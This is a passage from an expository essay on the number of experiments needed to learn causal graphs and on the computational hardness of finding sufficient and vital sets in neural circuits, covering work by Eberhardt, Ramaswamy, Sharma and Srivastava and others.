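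Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines worked out how many such experiments a causal graph requires in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005). They start from what one experiment can show about a single pair of parts, X and Y. If the experimenter randomises X but not Y, the result shows whether X influences Y. If X doesn't influence Y, either Y influences X or the two have no link. If the experimenter randomises neither, the result shows whether they are linked, but may not show the direction. Randomising both shows nothing about the pair. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs one experiment that randomises only one of the two parts, and a second that randomises either neither part or only the other one.

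If the experimenter can randomise only one part at a time, n − 1 experiments are enough for a system of n parts, provided n is greater than two. The experimenter then randomises at least one part of every pair, and the other experiments supply the second test that each pair needs. With fewer experiments, the experimenter would leave at least two parts unrandomised, and the direction of a link between them could remain unknown.

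### Eight parts in four experiments

Randomising several parts together takes far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. The method gives each part a different binary label, with one digit for each experiment. Each experiment randomises the parts whose digit for that experiment is 1 and leaves those with a 0 alone.

| Part | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
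| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for any two parts, at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. For parts 4 and 6, experiment 2 tests whether 4 influences 6, and experiment 1 tests whether 6 influences 4. For parts 2 and 4, experiment 2 tests whether 4 influences 2, and experiment 1 shows whether they are linked, because it leaves both alone.

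All three experiments randomise part 8, so none of them can show whether another part influences it. If part 3 never responds to part 8, for example, part 3 may influence part 8 or the two may have no link. A fourth experiment that randomises nothing can distinguish these cases. With only seven parts, the experimenter can leave out the label 111 and needs only three experiments.

Each extra experiment adds a digit, which doubles the number of available labels, so the number of experiments needed grows only as the logarithm of n. If the plan is fixed in advance, the number can't grow more slowly, because with too few digits two parts would share a label. Every experiment would then randomise both or neither, so the experiments might not show which one influences the other. Eberhardt and colleagues give the total as log₂(n) + 1, rounded down to a whole number.

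### A thousand parts

For 1,000 parts, this method takes ten experiments, but each one randomises around 500 parts at once, which few laboratories could do. If the experimenter can randomise at most k parts together, where k is less than half of n, Eberhardt and colleagues divide the parts into groups of k. They randomise one group per experiment, leaving out the last group. This takes n/k − 1 experiments and settles every pair whose members are in different groups. They then use labels to settle the pairs within each group. Since each of these experiments randomises only half a group, the experimenter can work on two groups at a time, which adds (n/2k) × log₂(k) experiments.

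| Parts randomised together | Formula | Experiments for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n − 1 | 999 |
| up to 10 | (n/k − 1) + (n/2k) × log₂(k) | about 265 |
| any number | log₂(n) + 1 | about 11 (10 after rounding down) |

The middle figure is slightly too low for the procedure itself, which takes 299 experiments because a group of ten needs four whole digits. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, reduce this to 182 by using labels with as few 1s as possible. For 1,000 parts, the experimenter leaves one part unrandomised, randomises 182 parts once each, and randomises the other 817 twice each, in a different pair of experiments for each part. That makes 1,816 randomisations, which just fit into 182 experiments of ten parts each. Eberhardt and colleagues had also presented their formula as the worst-case minimum, which can't be right if 182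 experiments are enough.

### When the assumptions fail

These totals assume that no unmeasured part influences two of the measured ones. Suppose a hidden part influences both X and Y, which don't influence each other. When the experimenter randomises neither, X and Y are correlated, so they seem to be linked. When the experimenter randomises X, Y doesn't respond. An experimenter following the rules above would wrongly conclude that Y influences X.

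Testing every pair in both directions solves this. For any two parts, each label must then have a 1 somewhere the other has a 0. Labels that are all different and have the same number of 1s always meet this condition. There are 1,716 labels with 13 digits and six 1s, but at most 924 suitable labels with 12 digits, so 1,000 parts need 13 experiments. Hyttinen and colleagues show that these experiments are enough to find the whole graph among the measured parts if the system is *linear*, meaning each part's value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise.

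Without linearity, 13 experiments still show which parts influence which, but not always whether the influence is direct. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* that, for some graphs, finding the direct influences despite hidden causes takes a number of experiments that grows in proportion to n, if the experiments are planned in advance. This is more than the roughly 2 × log₂(n) that Eberhardt and colleagues had conjectured would be enough.

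Feedback loops are a second difficulty. In a system without loops, finding that X influences Y rules out any influence of Y on X, but with loops both can be true. Loops are common in biology, for instance among the genes that control the daily body clock. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of experiments needed depends on the largest group of parts that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In the worst case, the experimenter needs at least as many experiments as this group has members, and at least one experiment has to randomise all but one member. If the largest such group among 1,000 parts has 50 members, the worst case is between 50 and 70 experiments. If all 1,000 parts belong to one group, it is at least 1,000. Linear systems are again much easier, since the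 13 experiments are enough even with loops.

Some unmeasured parts cause no errors. If X acts on Y only through an unmeasured part, the graph shows an arrow from X to Y, and "direct" means direct among the measured parts. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies a more extreme case, where the experimenter records only mixtures of the relevant variables and doesn't know which variables each intervention changed. Under its modelling assumptions, the number of different interventions needed still grows only as the logarithm of the number of hidden variables.

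The theory also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that influences don't cancel exactly. If X raises Y directly but lowers it by the same amount through Z, randomising X seems to have no effect on Y. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a weaker form of this assumption, but the number of interventions its method needs grows as n². The experimenter must also be able to intervene on enough parts at once to block every indirect path between two parts that have no direct link.

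Finally, the experimenter needs enough repetitions to know how often each result occurs. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) calculates how many are needed for chain reactions in which blocking one part stops everything downstream of it. The experimenter blocks each part in turn and treats any part that never becomes active in those runs as downstream. A mistake happens only if a part that isn't downstream stays inactive by chance in all of them. If such parts become active with probability at least q in each run, the chance of any mistake is at most n(n − 1)e^(−qr), where n is the number of parts and r is the number of runs for each blocked part. With 1,000 parts and q = 0.1, bringing this bound below 1% takes 185 runs per part, or 185,000 in total.

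Analyzing the data can also take many statistical tests. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that, for a system of n parts, methods based on yes-or-no statistical tests need at least n(n − 1)/2 tests in the worst case, which is 499,500 for 1,000 parts. These tests are calculations on existing data rather than new experiments, but with so many of them, each has to be very reliable.

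### Using earlier results to choose the next experiment

The label method plans every experiment in advance. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) proves that using earlier results to choose the next experiment doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case if the choice follows a fixed rule. For any such rule, there is a graph for which the experiments still have to separate every pair.

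Choosing which parts to randomise at random reduces the number of experiments. Suppose every pair is linked, so the parts have a hidden order in which earlier ones influence later ones. The experimenter randomises a randomly chosen half of the parts. This shows the order of any two parts from different halves, and of any two from the same half that have a part from the other half between them. The only unsettled pairs are within runs of consecutive parts that all landed in the same half. Among 1,000 parts, the longest run has about ten members, like the longest run of heads or tails in 1,000 coin tosses. Four more experiments with labels can sort out all the runs at the same time, for a total of about five instead of ten. In general, the number of experiments grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of parts.

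Graphs with fewer links are easier, because two parts without a link can share a label. Suppose observation shows that 1,000 parts form a single chain, but gives none of the directions. One experiment that randomises every second part settles all of them. If the experimenter can randomise only one part at a time, they need at most ten experiments. Observation would have revealed any two arrows pointing into the same part, so all the arrows must point away from a single starting part. Randomising the middle part shows which side the start is on, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it.

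*Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes a general guarantee that, for any graph without loops, an adaptive method needs at most about log n times as many experiments as someone who already knew the graph would need to confirm it. The guarantee fails when the experimenter wants to know only certain arrows. The paper constructs graphs where one well-chosen experiment would settle all the arrows of interest, but an experimenter who doesn't know the graph may need many.

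### Large random networks

Worst-case graphs may be unlike real ones, so some researchers study random graphs instead. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025), the experimenter intervenes on randomly chosen parts, one at a time, then looks for the order of parts that best fits the results. The error is the share of the graph's arrows that run against this order.

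Experimenters can sometimes work out which of two linked parts influences the other without intervening on either. Suppose X and Y are linked, and intervening on a third part affects Y but not X. Y can't influence X, because the effect would have carried on to X, so X must influence Y. In dense networks, where each possible link exists with a fixed probability, the expected error falls towards zero as the network grows. In sparse networks, where the average number of links per part stays constant, the theory guarantees only that the expected error stays below a fixed limit. But the error varies less between networks as they get larger, so experimenters can predict it better.

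Simulations with 30 to 2,000 parts showed this shrinking variation in every type of network except one dominated by a few highly connected hubs. The theory allows hidden common causes, but it excludes loops and assumes that every intervention has a measurable effect downstream. It also doesn't make the number of experiments grow only logarithmically with the number of parts. The simulations intervened on 25%, 50% or 75% of the parts, so a system with 2,000 parts still involved at least about 500 interventions.

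### Why this does not contradict the exponential bounds

Danks and colleagues were also looking for a graph of direct influences, and their worst case for nine genes was 472,392 experiments. The formula of Eberhardt and colleagues gives four experiments for nine parts. Glymour co-wrote both papers, and the results are compatible because Danks and colleagues count each new setting of the genes as a new experiment, whereas a single randomised experiment runs through many settings. If X influences Y only when the other parts are in one rare combination, a randomised experiment will eventually reveal this, but it may need an enormous number of repetitions.

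*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system of 1,001 parts. A coin toss turns a root part on or off, and 500 first-layer parts copy it. Each of 500 second-layer parts is on if the root and its own selection of first-layer parts are all on. Without intervention, all the parts are always in the same state, so observation can't reveal the selections. Silencing one first-layer part turns off every second-layer part that depends on it, while the others are still on half the time. Silencing the first-layer parts one at a time therefore reveals the whole graph in 500 settings. Emadi proves that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer if every experiment holds the chosen parts at fixed values.

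In principle, one experiment that sets every first-layer part by coin toss would also contain all the information. But a second-layer part that depends on 30 others would be on in only about one in 2 billion repetitions.

The graph also contains much less information than a full table of results. In a graph without loops, each pair of parts has an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. For 1,000 parts, fewer than 800,000 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify the whole graph, while the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, one for each pattern of silenced parts.

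In the earlier system with 40 parts and a hidden set of 20, finding the set could take more than 137 billion experiments, but finding the graph is easy. Each part directly influences the output, and switching one part changes the output in about one in eight random patterns of the other 39. A single experiment that randomises all 40 parts would reveal all 40 arrows in a few thousand repetitions. But the arrows are the same whichever set is hidden, and even if there is no hidden set.

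### Same graph, different sufficient sets

The smallest example has two parts, P and Q, which are both on unless silenced. In one circuit the output is on only when both P and Q are on, and in the other it is on when at least one is. Both circuits have the same graph, with one arrow from P to the output and one from Q.

| Left active | Output needs both | Output needs either |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | yes | yes |
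| P | no | yes |
| Q | no | yes |
| none | no | no |

Both parts are vital in the first circuit, where {P, Q} is the only sufficient set, but neither is vital in the second, where {P} and {Q} are each sufficient. Someone with only the graph couldn't tell whether the behaviour would survive the loss of P.

The data that revealed the graph can often reveal the rule too. If the experimenter randomises P and Q together, all four combinations soon occur and the two circuits are easy to tell apart. But for a part with 40 inputs, most combinations would not occur in any realistic number of repetitions.

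A graph can be more useful when combined with observations. Emadi proves that if the noise in each part is independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, the graph and the exact frequencies of those combinations together determine the result of every intervention. The four-part circuit from the beginning doesn't meet the second condition, because recordings of the undisturbed circuit never show A and B on while C and D are off.

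Some mechanisms differ in ways that an experimenter can't detect even by setting every part. In another of Emadi's examples, Y is either a coin toss unaffected by X, or the same coin toss reversed whenever X is on. In both cases Y is on half the time, whatever value the experimenter gives X. In the second case, changing X would have reversed Y on every occasion, but to see this the experimenter would have to repeat the same occasion with the same coin toss and a different X.

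## Does knowing the complete wiring make full understanding feasible?

Two circuits with the same wiring can have different sufficient sets, because their parts may follow different rules. Ramaswamy proved in 2019 that even someone who knows a neural circuit's wiring and every rule can't, in the worst case, quickly work out which parts are sufficient for the behaviour, unless P = NP. In 2020, Sharma and Srivastava proved that in circuits with feedback loops, even predicting whether the behaviour will ever occur can be infeasible.

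### An experimenter with every advantage

Ramaswamy imagines an experimenter with better equipment than any real laboratory has. The experimenter knows the *connectome*, the complete map of the animal's neurons and the connections between them. (Ramaswamy notes that in practice, researchers can map it only after the experiments.) In each experiment, the experimenter chooses which neurons to stimulate and which to inhibit at each moment, then records the activity of every neuron and whether the behaviour occurred. The experimenter can use these results to choose the next experiment.

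Questions that are hard for this experimenter are at least as hard for a more limited one, such as one who can change only the neurons in a microscope's field of view. An exact computer simulation of the brain wouldn't help either, because running it gives the same information as an experiment. Ramaswamy's proofs cover any present or future technique whose experiments a computer could simulate in a polynomial number of steps.

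### Six questions with short answers

Ramaswamy's test of full understanding has three questions about sufficient sets and three about *vital sets*. A vital set is a group of parts that includes at least one member of every sufficient set. A vital part is a vital set with one member. Silencing the whole group leaves no sufficient set intact, so the behaviour stops whatever else the experimenter silences. In the four-part circuit from the beginning, {B, C} is a vital set because every sufficient set contains B or C. It is minimal because neither B nor C is a vital set by itself.

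| Question | Answer for the four-part circuit |
|---|---|
| 1. Find a sufficient set of k parts, or report that there is none | for k = 3, {A, C, D} or {A, B, D} |
| 2. Find a minimal sufficient set of k parts, or report that there is none | for k = 3, {A, C, D} |
| 3. Find a minimum sufficient set | {A, B} |
| 4. Find all the vital parts | A |
| 5. Count the minimal vital sets of k parts | for k = 2, there are two |
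| 6. Find a minimal vital set of k parts, or report that there is none | for k = 2, {B, C} or {B, D} |

Ramaswamy worded each question so that its answer is short. If any 20 of a system's 40 parts are enough for the behaviour but no 19 are, the system has 137,846,528,820 minimal sufficient sets. Nobody could list them all in a reasonable time, however well they understood the system, so a question that asked for the list would be hard just because its answer is long. Naming one sufficient set in a system of n parts takes at most n names, and the number of minimal sufficient sets in this example has only 12 digits.

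### When a description counts as full understanding

Ramaswamy calls a description of a circuit *comprehensive* if it passes his test of full understanding and its length grows only polynomially with n. His formal definition requires quick answers to only one of the six questions.

The formal definition uses a *Cook reduction*. When we turned groups of strangers into cliques, each instance of one problem became a single instance of the other. A Cook reduction can instead use a method for the second problem many times, with calculations in between. Ramaswamy requires a Cook reduction from one of the six questions to the task of producing the description, so anyone with a fast way to produce comprehensive descriptions could also answer that question quickly. If none of the six questions has a fast general method, comprehensive understanding doesn't have one either, whatever form the description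 takes.

A wiring diagram that includes every neuron's rules fails this test unless P = NP. A list of the answers to all six questions for every value of k would pass, and it would be short because each answer is short. So every circuit has a comprehensive description, but finding it is difficult.

### Turning friendships into a neural circuit

For the first three questions, Ramaswamy starts from the clique problem: given a network of friendships and a number k, are there k people who are all friends with one another? He turns the network into a neural circuit as follows:

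1. A sensory neuron fires once when the stimulus arrives. A motor neuron produces the behaviour by firing.
2. Between them are *interneurons*, one for each person. If two people are friends, their interneurons excite each other.
3. The sensory neuron excites every interneuron strongly enough to make it fire. After that, an interneuron fires only if at least k − 1 other interneurons excite it at the same time.
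4. Every interneuron also excites the motor neuron, but weakly. The motor neuron fires if all the interneurons fire at once, or if k of them fire together twice in a row.

A *volley* is a group of spikes that arrive together. The circuit therefore tests whether k interneurons can produce two full volleys. The sensory neuron makes all k fire in the first volley, but they have to make one another fire in the second.

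Suppose four people, a, b, c and d, have the friendships ab, bc, ac and cd, and let k = 3. An interneuron needs two spikes from other interneurons to fire in the second volley. Suppose also that a spike reaching the motor neuron counts as 1 when it arrives and as 1/3 one step later, and that the motor neuron fires when the total reaches 4. All four interneurons firing at once give 4, and so do two consecutive volleys of three, since 3 + 3 × 1/3 = 4, but a single volley of three gives only 3.

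The experimenter leaves the sensory and motor neurons active and silences one interneuron at a time:

| Interneurons left active | Spikes each receives from the others | Second volley | Total at the motor neuron | Behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a: 2, b: 2, c: 2 | a, b, c | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |
| a, b, d | a: 1, b: 1, d: 0 | none | 0 + 1 = 1 | no |
| a, c, d | a: 1, c: 2, d: 1 | c | 1 + 1 = 2 | no |
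| b, c, d | b: 1, c: 2, d: 1 | c | 1 + 1 = 2 | no |

When a, b and c are active, each interneuron receives spikes from the other two, so all three fire again and the motor neuron fires. When b, c and d are active, b and d each receive only one spike, from c, because they aren't connected to each other. Only c fires again, so the behaviour doesn't occur.

The same reasoning works for any network. For k interneurons to fire twice, each must receive spikes from all k − 1 others, so all k must be connected to one another. Fewer than k interneurons can never make the motor neuron fire. The circuit therefore has a sufficient set of k + 2 neurons (k interneurons plus the sensory and motor neurons) exactly when the network has a clique of k people. Any such set is also minimal and minimum, so the same circuit shows that questions 2 and 3 are hard too.

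The experimenter can read all the friendships off the connectome and knows that every interneuron follows the same rule, but still has to find the clique. With 1,000 interneurons and k = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20. One experiment can check any one of these sets, but a fast method that always found the right one would also find cliques quickly in every network, which would prove that P = NP.

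Ramaswamy shows that the yes-or-no version of question 1 is in NP, because one experiment can check a proposed sufficient set. He leaves open whether the same is true for questions 2 and 3. In a non-monotone circuit, removing the parts of a set one at a time doesn't prove that the set is minimal, because a much smaller subset might also work.

### What the theorem limits

Ramaswamy's theorem covers the whole procedure of choosing experiments, running them and working out the answer. Unless P = NP, no such procedure can answer any of the six questions for every circuit in a polynomial number of steps. He counts experiments as steps because a computer could simulate each one quickly. A short series of experiments, with quick calculations to choose and interpret them, would therefore give a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The theorem doesn't determine how the work divides between experiments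 and calculation.

He states the conclusion more strongly, writing that the questions require exponentially many experiments unless P = NP. But even if P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial growth. The number of steps might still grow more slowly than exponentially, for instance as n raised to the power log n. To rule out such growth, theorists need a stronger conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis*.

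### Vital parts

Question 4, finding all the vital parts, is easy in a monotone system because silencing each part on its own identifies the vital ones in n experiments. So a hard case needs a different circuit, one that isn't monotone.

Ramaswamy gets this by adding a *coincidence generator*, a pair of neurons between the interneurons and the motor neuron. One of the two receives its input late, by roughly the time between two volleys, so the first volley reaches it at about the same time as the second reaches its partner. Ramaswamy sets the delay, and how quickly each neuron responds, so that the two fire together only if both volleys contain exactly k spikes. The motor neuron now fires if all the interneurons fire at once, or if it receives spikes from both generator neurons together. Two volleys from k interneurons no longer have any effect without the generator.

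For the network with friendships ab, bc, ac and cd, this circuit has eight neurons and five sufficient sets, all of which include the sensory and motor neurons. Four of the sets also contain all the interneurons and differ only in which of the two generator neurons they include, if any. The fifth also contains a, b, c and both generator neurons. Only a, b, c and the sensory and motor neurons belong to all five sets, so the circuit has five vital parts.

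If a and c were not friends, there would be no clique of three, and the fifth set would no longer be sufficient. All four interneurons would then be vital, for a total of six vital parts. In general, a network of n people with no clique of size k gives a circuit with n + 2 vital parts, and a network with such a clique gives at most k + 2. Anyone who could find the vital parts quickly could therefore tell whether there is a clique by counting them. (If k equals n, it is enough to check whether everyone is friends with everyone else.)

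Suppose we add a fifth person, e, who has no friends. If the experimenter silences only d, then a, b, c and e fire in the first volley. That is one spike too many for the coincidence generator and one too few for the direct route, so the behaviour stops. Silencing e as well restores it. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that d is vital. In a larger network, restoring the behaviour might require silencing hundreds of interneurons together, leaving exactly one clique active.

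Ramaswamy had already used this construction in his 2018 paper, but he wrongly stated there that the network has a clique of size k exactly when the circuit has k + 2 vital parts. If the network has two cliques of three people with only one person in common, only that person's interneuron and the sensory and motor neurons are vital, so the circuit has three vital parts instead of five. The 2019 version corrects this by allowing any number of vital parts up to k + 2.

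### Minimal vital sets

For question 6, Ramaswamy uses the *hitting set* problem, which is also NP-hard. Given a list of committees, the problem is to choose at most k people so that every committee includes at least one of them. Suppose the committees are {w, x}, {x, y} and {y, z}, and k = 2. Choosing x and y, x and z, or w and y works. Choosing w and z fails because neither is on the second committee.

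The corresponding circuit has two layers between the sensory and motor neurons. The first has one neuron for each person, and the sensory neuron makes all of them fire. The second has several identical neurons for each committee, which fire only if the neurons for all the committee's members fire. Any second-layer neuron can make the motor neuron fire on its own. To stop the behaviour by silencing first-layer neurons, the experimenter has to silence the neuron of at least one member of every committee, so the people whose neurons are silenced form a hitting set.

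If each committee had only one neuron, the experimenter could stop the behaviour by silencing the neuron for {w, x} and the neuron for y, but this wouldn't give two people who cover all the committees. Ramaswamy therefore gives each committee k + 1 identical neurons, or three in this example. To disable a committee through the second layer, the experimenter now has to silence all three, which is more than k. So a minimal vital set of two neurons must consist only of neurons for people, and it exists exactly when there is a minimal hitting set of two people.

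Finding a hitting set of at most k people requires using a method for question 6 once for each size from 1 to k, which a Cook reduction allows. The committee circuit has only excitatory connections and is monotone, so monotonicity doesn't make question 6 easy, although it does make question 4 easy.

### Why modules may not help

Koch suggested that biological systems might be easier to understand if they consist of *modules*, groups of parts that work largely independently. But Ramaswamy constructed a highly modular circuit for which question 5, which asks for the number of minimal vital sets, is still hard to answer.

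Each module contains a copy of the interneurons and a coincidence generator, and all the modules share one sensory neuron and one motor neuron. The sensory neuron's signal reaches each module after a different delay, so spikes from different modules can't add up at the motor neuron. Any working module can produce the behaviour by itself. The motor neuron also inhibits the modules, so it fires only once per stimulus.

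Suppose a circuit has ten modules based on the network with friendships ab, bc, ac and cd. To stop the behaviour without silencing the sensory or motor neuron, the experimenter has to disable all ten modules. A vital set of ten neurons must therefore consist of one neuron from each module, each vital within its own module. In each module that neuron can be a, b or c, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such sets. If a and c were not friends, d would be vital too, and there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The experimenter could therefore tell from the number of minimal vital sets whether the network contains a clique of three, so a fast way of counting them would again be a fast way of solving the clique problem.

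The modules don't have to be identical. Ramaswamy describes additions that can make them look as different as desired without changing the result. He also notes that experimenters would first have to identify the modules, and that large modules may be very hard to understand.

In this construction, all the difficulty is inside the modules, each of which is as hard to understand as the original circuit, so it doesn't show that a circuit made of small, known modules would be hard. A module of ten neurons has only 1,024 silencing patterns, and an experimenter who could study each module separately could try them all. Ramaswamy accepts that modularity may help in many cases but argues that researchers can't assume it will. The same applies to the hope that only a small region of the brain matters for a given behaviour. One per cent of a brain with 100,000 neurons is still 1,000 neurons, far too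 many for an exhaustive search.

### More realistic wiring

The simplest of these circuits don't look much like brains, because all their interneurons are excitatory and every connection between interneurons runs in both directions. Ramaswamy fixes both problems by adding any number of extra interneurons, excitatory or inhibitory, each with connections to at most k − 2 others. These extra neurons have too few inputs to receive the k − 1 spikes they would need to join the second volley. The additions can make two-way connections as rare as desired and give the circuit a realistic proportion of inhibitory neurons, but the sufficient sets still depend on whether the original network has a clique.

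The circuits can also contain large groups of neurons that are all connected to one another, and such groups don't appear in reconstructions of brain tissue. To avoid these groups, Ramaswamy replaces each connection between two interneurons with a small relay circuit that passes a spike from one to the other and fails if the experimenter silences any of its neurons. With five neurons in each relay, the three connections among a, b and c add 15 neurons to their sufficient set.

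But the relays can make the clique's sufficient set larger than the one in which all the interneurons fire at once, so a search for sets of that size might find the wrong kind. Ramaswamy therefore adds more interneurons that must also fire for the direct route to work, so that route's set is again the larger one. The final circuit has no large cliques but is just as hard. These changes show that the proofs don't depend on a few obviously unrealistic features, though they don't show that any real brain contains such a circuit.

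Ramaswamy posted the paper on the preprint server bioRxiv in May 2019. Referees for the journal eLife reviewed it in June 2020. They accepted the proofs as rigorous but asked for more realistic examples and a clearer warning that the results concern the worst case. The paper was then in revision. Ramaswamy's publication list from March 2021 included only the preprint, and bioRxiv showed no later version or journal publication in April 2024.

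### Circuits that can run for years

Sharma and Srivastava released the most direct follow-up in the same month as the eLife review. They study the model that the four-part circuit follows, and make every neuron a *threshold neuron*, which multiplies each active input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold. As in that circuit, the behaviour occurs if the output neuron ever fires.

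Ramaswamy's circuits respond within a few steps, so a computer can simulate an experiment on them quickly. Sharma and Srivastava ask how hard simulation is for *recurrent* circuits, which contain feedback loops. In a circuit of n neurons without loops, a signal must reach the output or die out within n steps. With loops, activity can continue for much longer, because n on/off neurons have 2ⁿ possible states. A computer can simulate the circuit for 2ⁿ steps. If the output hasn't fired by then, it never will, because the circuit has begun to repeat itself.

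Such a simulation takes little memory, since the computer stores only the current state and the number of steps so far, but it may take an enormous amount of time. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can check every possible solution in turn, reusing the same memory. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. Sharma and Srivastava prove that predicting whether the output of a recurrent circuit will ever fire is PSPACE-hard. Even if P equals NP, no fast general method exists unless P also equals PSPACE.

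The proof starts from a type of logic problem that works like a game. Two players take turns setting variables to 0 or 1, and the first player wins if a given formula is true at the end. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always win. For example, suppose the first player sets x₃, the opponent sets x₂, and the first player sets x₁. The formula is true if x₃ is 1 and x₁ differs from x₂. The first player can always win by setting x₃ to 1 and then setting x₁ to the opposite of x₂. With many variables and a complicated formula, this problem is PSPACE-hard.

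Sharma and Srivastava build a circuit that plays through every possible game. Its main component is a counter, whose neurons represent the digits of a binary number. The first digit changes at every step, the second at every second step, the third at every fourth, and so on. The first digit requires only two neurons, which excite each other so that a spike passes back and forth between them. The lower digits set the rate at which each further digit changes, and chains of neurons delay the faster digits so that all the digits line up.

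Other neurons test the formula for each number and combine the results. In the example, with the variables written in the order x₃x₂x₁, the formula is true for 101 and 110. When the counter reaches 101, a pair of neurons begins to store a signal that the first player can win if the opponent chooses 0. At 110, another neuron signals that the first player can also win if the opponent chooses 1. The two signals together make the output fire. The stored signal disappears when x₃ changes, because both wins must follow the same opening move.

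For 40 variables, the counter needs fewer than 2,000 neurons but takes about 1.1 trillion steps to go through all the numbers. If each step took a millisecond, a single experiment could last 35 years. Each neuron is very simple, with whole-number weights and thresholds between −2 and 2 and at most six connections. This limit on connections rules out large, densely connected groups of neurons, so the difficulty comes from the circuit's loops.

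Ramaswamy compared his results with Alan Turing's *halting problem*. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Whether a circuit's output will ever fire is a similar question, but it concerns a machine with limited memory, so a computer could always answer it in principle. Finding the answer may still take unreasonably long.

### From simulation to sufficient sets

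Sharma and Srivastava use the same circuit to show that Ramaswamy's first four questions are PSPACE-hard. Only one neuron, R, sends signals to the output. If the output eventually fires, every sufficient set must contain the input, the output and R, so it has at least three members. If the output never fires, they count a set as sufficient if it also leaves the output silent, so the input and output neurons alone form a sufficient set of two.

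A sufficient set of two neurons therefore exists exactly when the output never fires, so finding a minimum sufficient set and counting its neurons would solve the logic problem. Similarly, the circuit has a vital part other than the input and output exactly when the output fires, because R is then vital.

Ramaswamy left open whether it is easier to find a sufficient set that is close to the smallest possible size. Sharma and Srivastava prove that this is PSPACE-hard too, even when the set may be up to c × log₂(N) times the minimum size, where N is the number of neurons in the circuit and c is any fixed whole number. With a million neurons and c = 5, the set could be about 100 times as large as necessary.

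To see why, suppose a circuit has a million neurons and c = 1, so the method may return a set up to 20 times the minimum size. If the output never fires, the minimum is two neurons, so the method returns at most 40. A larger set would prove that the output fires. If the set has 40 neurons or fewer, a computer can simulate them alone. They have at most 2⁴⁰ states, or about a million squared, so the simulation takes polynomial time. Because a sufficient set behaves like the whole circuit, the simulation shows whether the full circuit's output fires. A fast approximate method would therefore solve the original problem exactly.

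In these proofs, sufficient sets are hard to find because it is hard to determine whether the behaviour occurs at all. In Ramaswamy's setting, the experimenter has already seen the intact animal perform the behaviour, which for this particular circuit would settle the difficult part of the question. These proofs therefore don't show that sufficient sets are PSPACE-hard to find once the experimenter knows that the behaviour occurs. Ramaswamy's own proofs don't have this gap, since his complete circuits always produce the behaviour.

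The proof of PSPACE-hardness no longer applies if an experimenter counts the behaviour only when it occurs within a few seconds of the stimulus, because a computer then has to simulate only those few seconds. The problem is still hard for Ramaswamy's circuits under this time limit, because they respond either almost immediately or not at all.

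## Do the hardness proofs limit what an experimenter can do?

Ramaswamy's proofs limit the combined work of experiments and calculations, so the experiments may not be the part that takes the most work. An experimenter who already knows the wiring and rules of one of Ramaswamy's circuits doesn't need to run any experiments.

### From computing steps to experiments

Ramaswamy's conclusion about the number of experiments relies on a computer being able to simulate each one quickly, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of neurons. The conclusion ignores the work of choosing and interpreting the experiments. Suppose a procedure uses q experiments, a computer takes s steps to simulate each one, and choosing and interpreting them takes another c steps in total. The computer then needs q × s + c steps. If P ≠ NP, this total grows faster than any polynomial for the hardest circuits.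 Since s is small, q or c must be large, but it does not follow that q is large.

Ramaswamy points out that the limits on algorithms apply to people who design experiments as well as to computers. That is a good reason to take c into account. But in a laboratory, calculations use computer time and experiments use animals, so it matters whether a study needs many calculations or many experiments.

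In his clique circuit, q can be zero, because the experimenter can use a computer to search the known friendships for a clique. The search may take a long time, but it requires no experiments, or one to confirm the answer. The same is true of any system whose wiring and rules are all known, including an artificial neural network.

### Known wiring, unknown rules

In Ramaswamy's formal definition of the problem, the experimenter starts with only the connectome, which may not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to run experiments, and may need exponentially many whether or not P equals NP.

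A neuron with 40 inputs might fire only when all its excitatory inputs are active and all its inhibitory ones are silent. The experimenter can set every input and see whether the neuron fires, but doesn't know which inputs are excitatory and which are inhibitory. Only one of the 2⁴⁰ input combinations makes the neuron fire, so in the worst case the experimenter needs about 1.1 trillion experiments, for the same reason as with the hidden set among 40 parts.

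The experimenter would need only 40 experiments if they could also measure small voltage changes in the neuron when it doesn't fire. They could then activate each input alone and see whether the voltage goes up or down. Without that measurement, they would still need 1.1 trillion experiments, even if P = NP were proved.

### Learning with an NP oracle

Theorists can separate the number of experiments needed from the amount of computation by imagining an *NP oracle*, a device that solves any problem in NP in a single step. If an experimenter with such a device still needs many experiments, the difficulty of solving NP problems isn't the reason.

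*Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) summarises results that Tamon, Nader Bshouty and three colleagues published in 1996. One result is that a randomised method can learn an unknown circuit of on/off gates in polynomial time, using polynomially many proposed models, if the learner has an NP oracle as well as an equivalence oracle that returns counterexamples.

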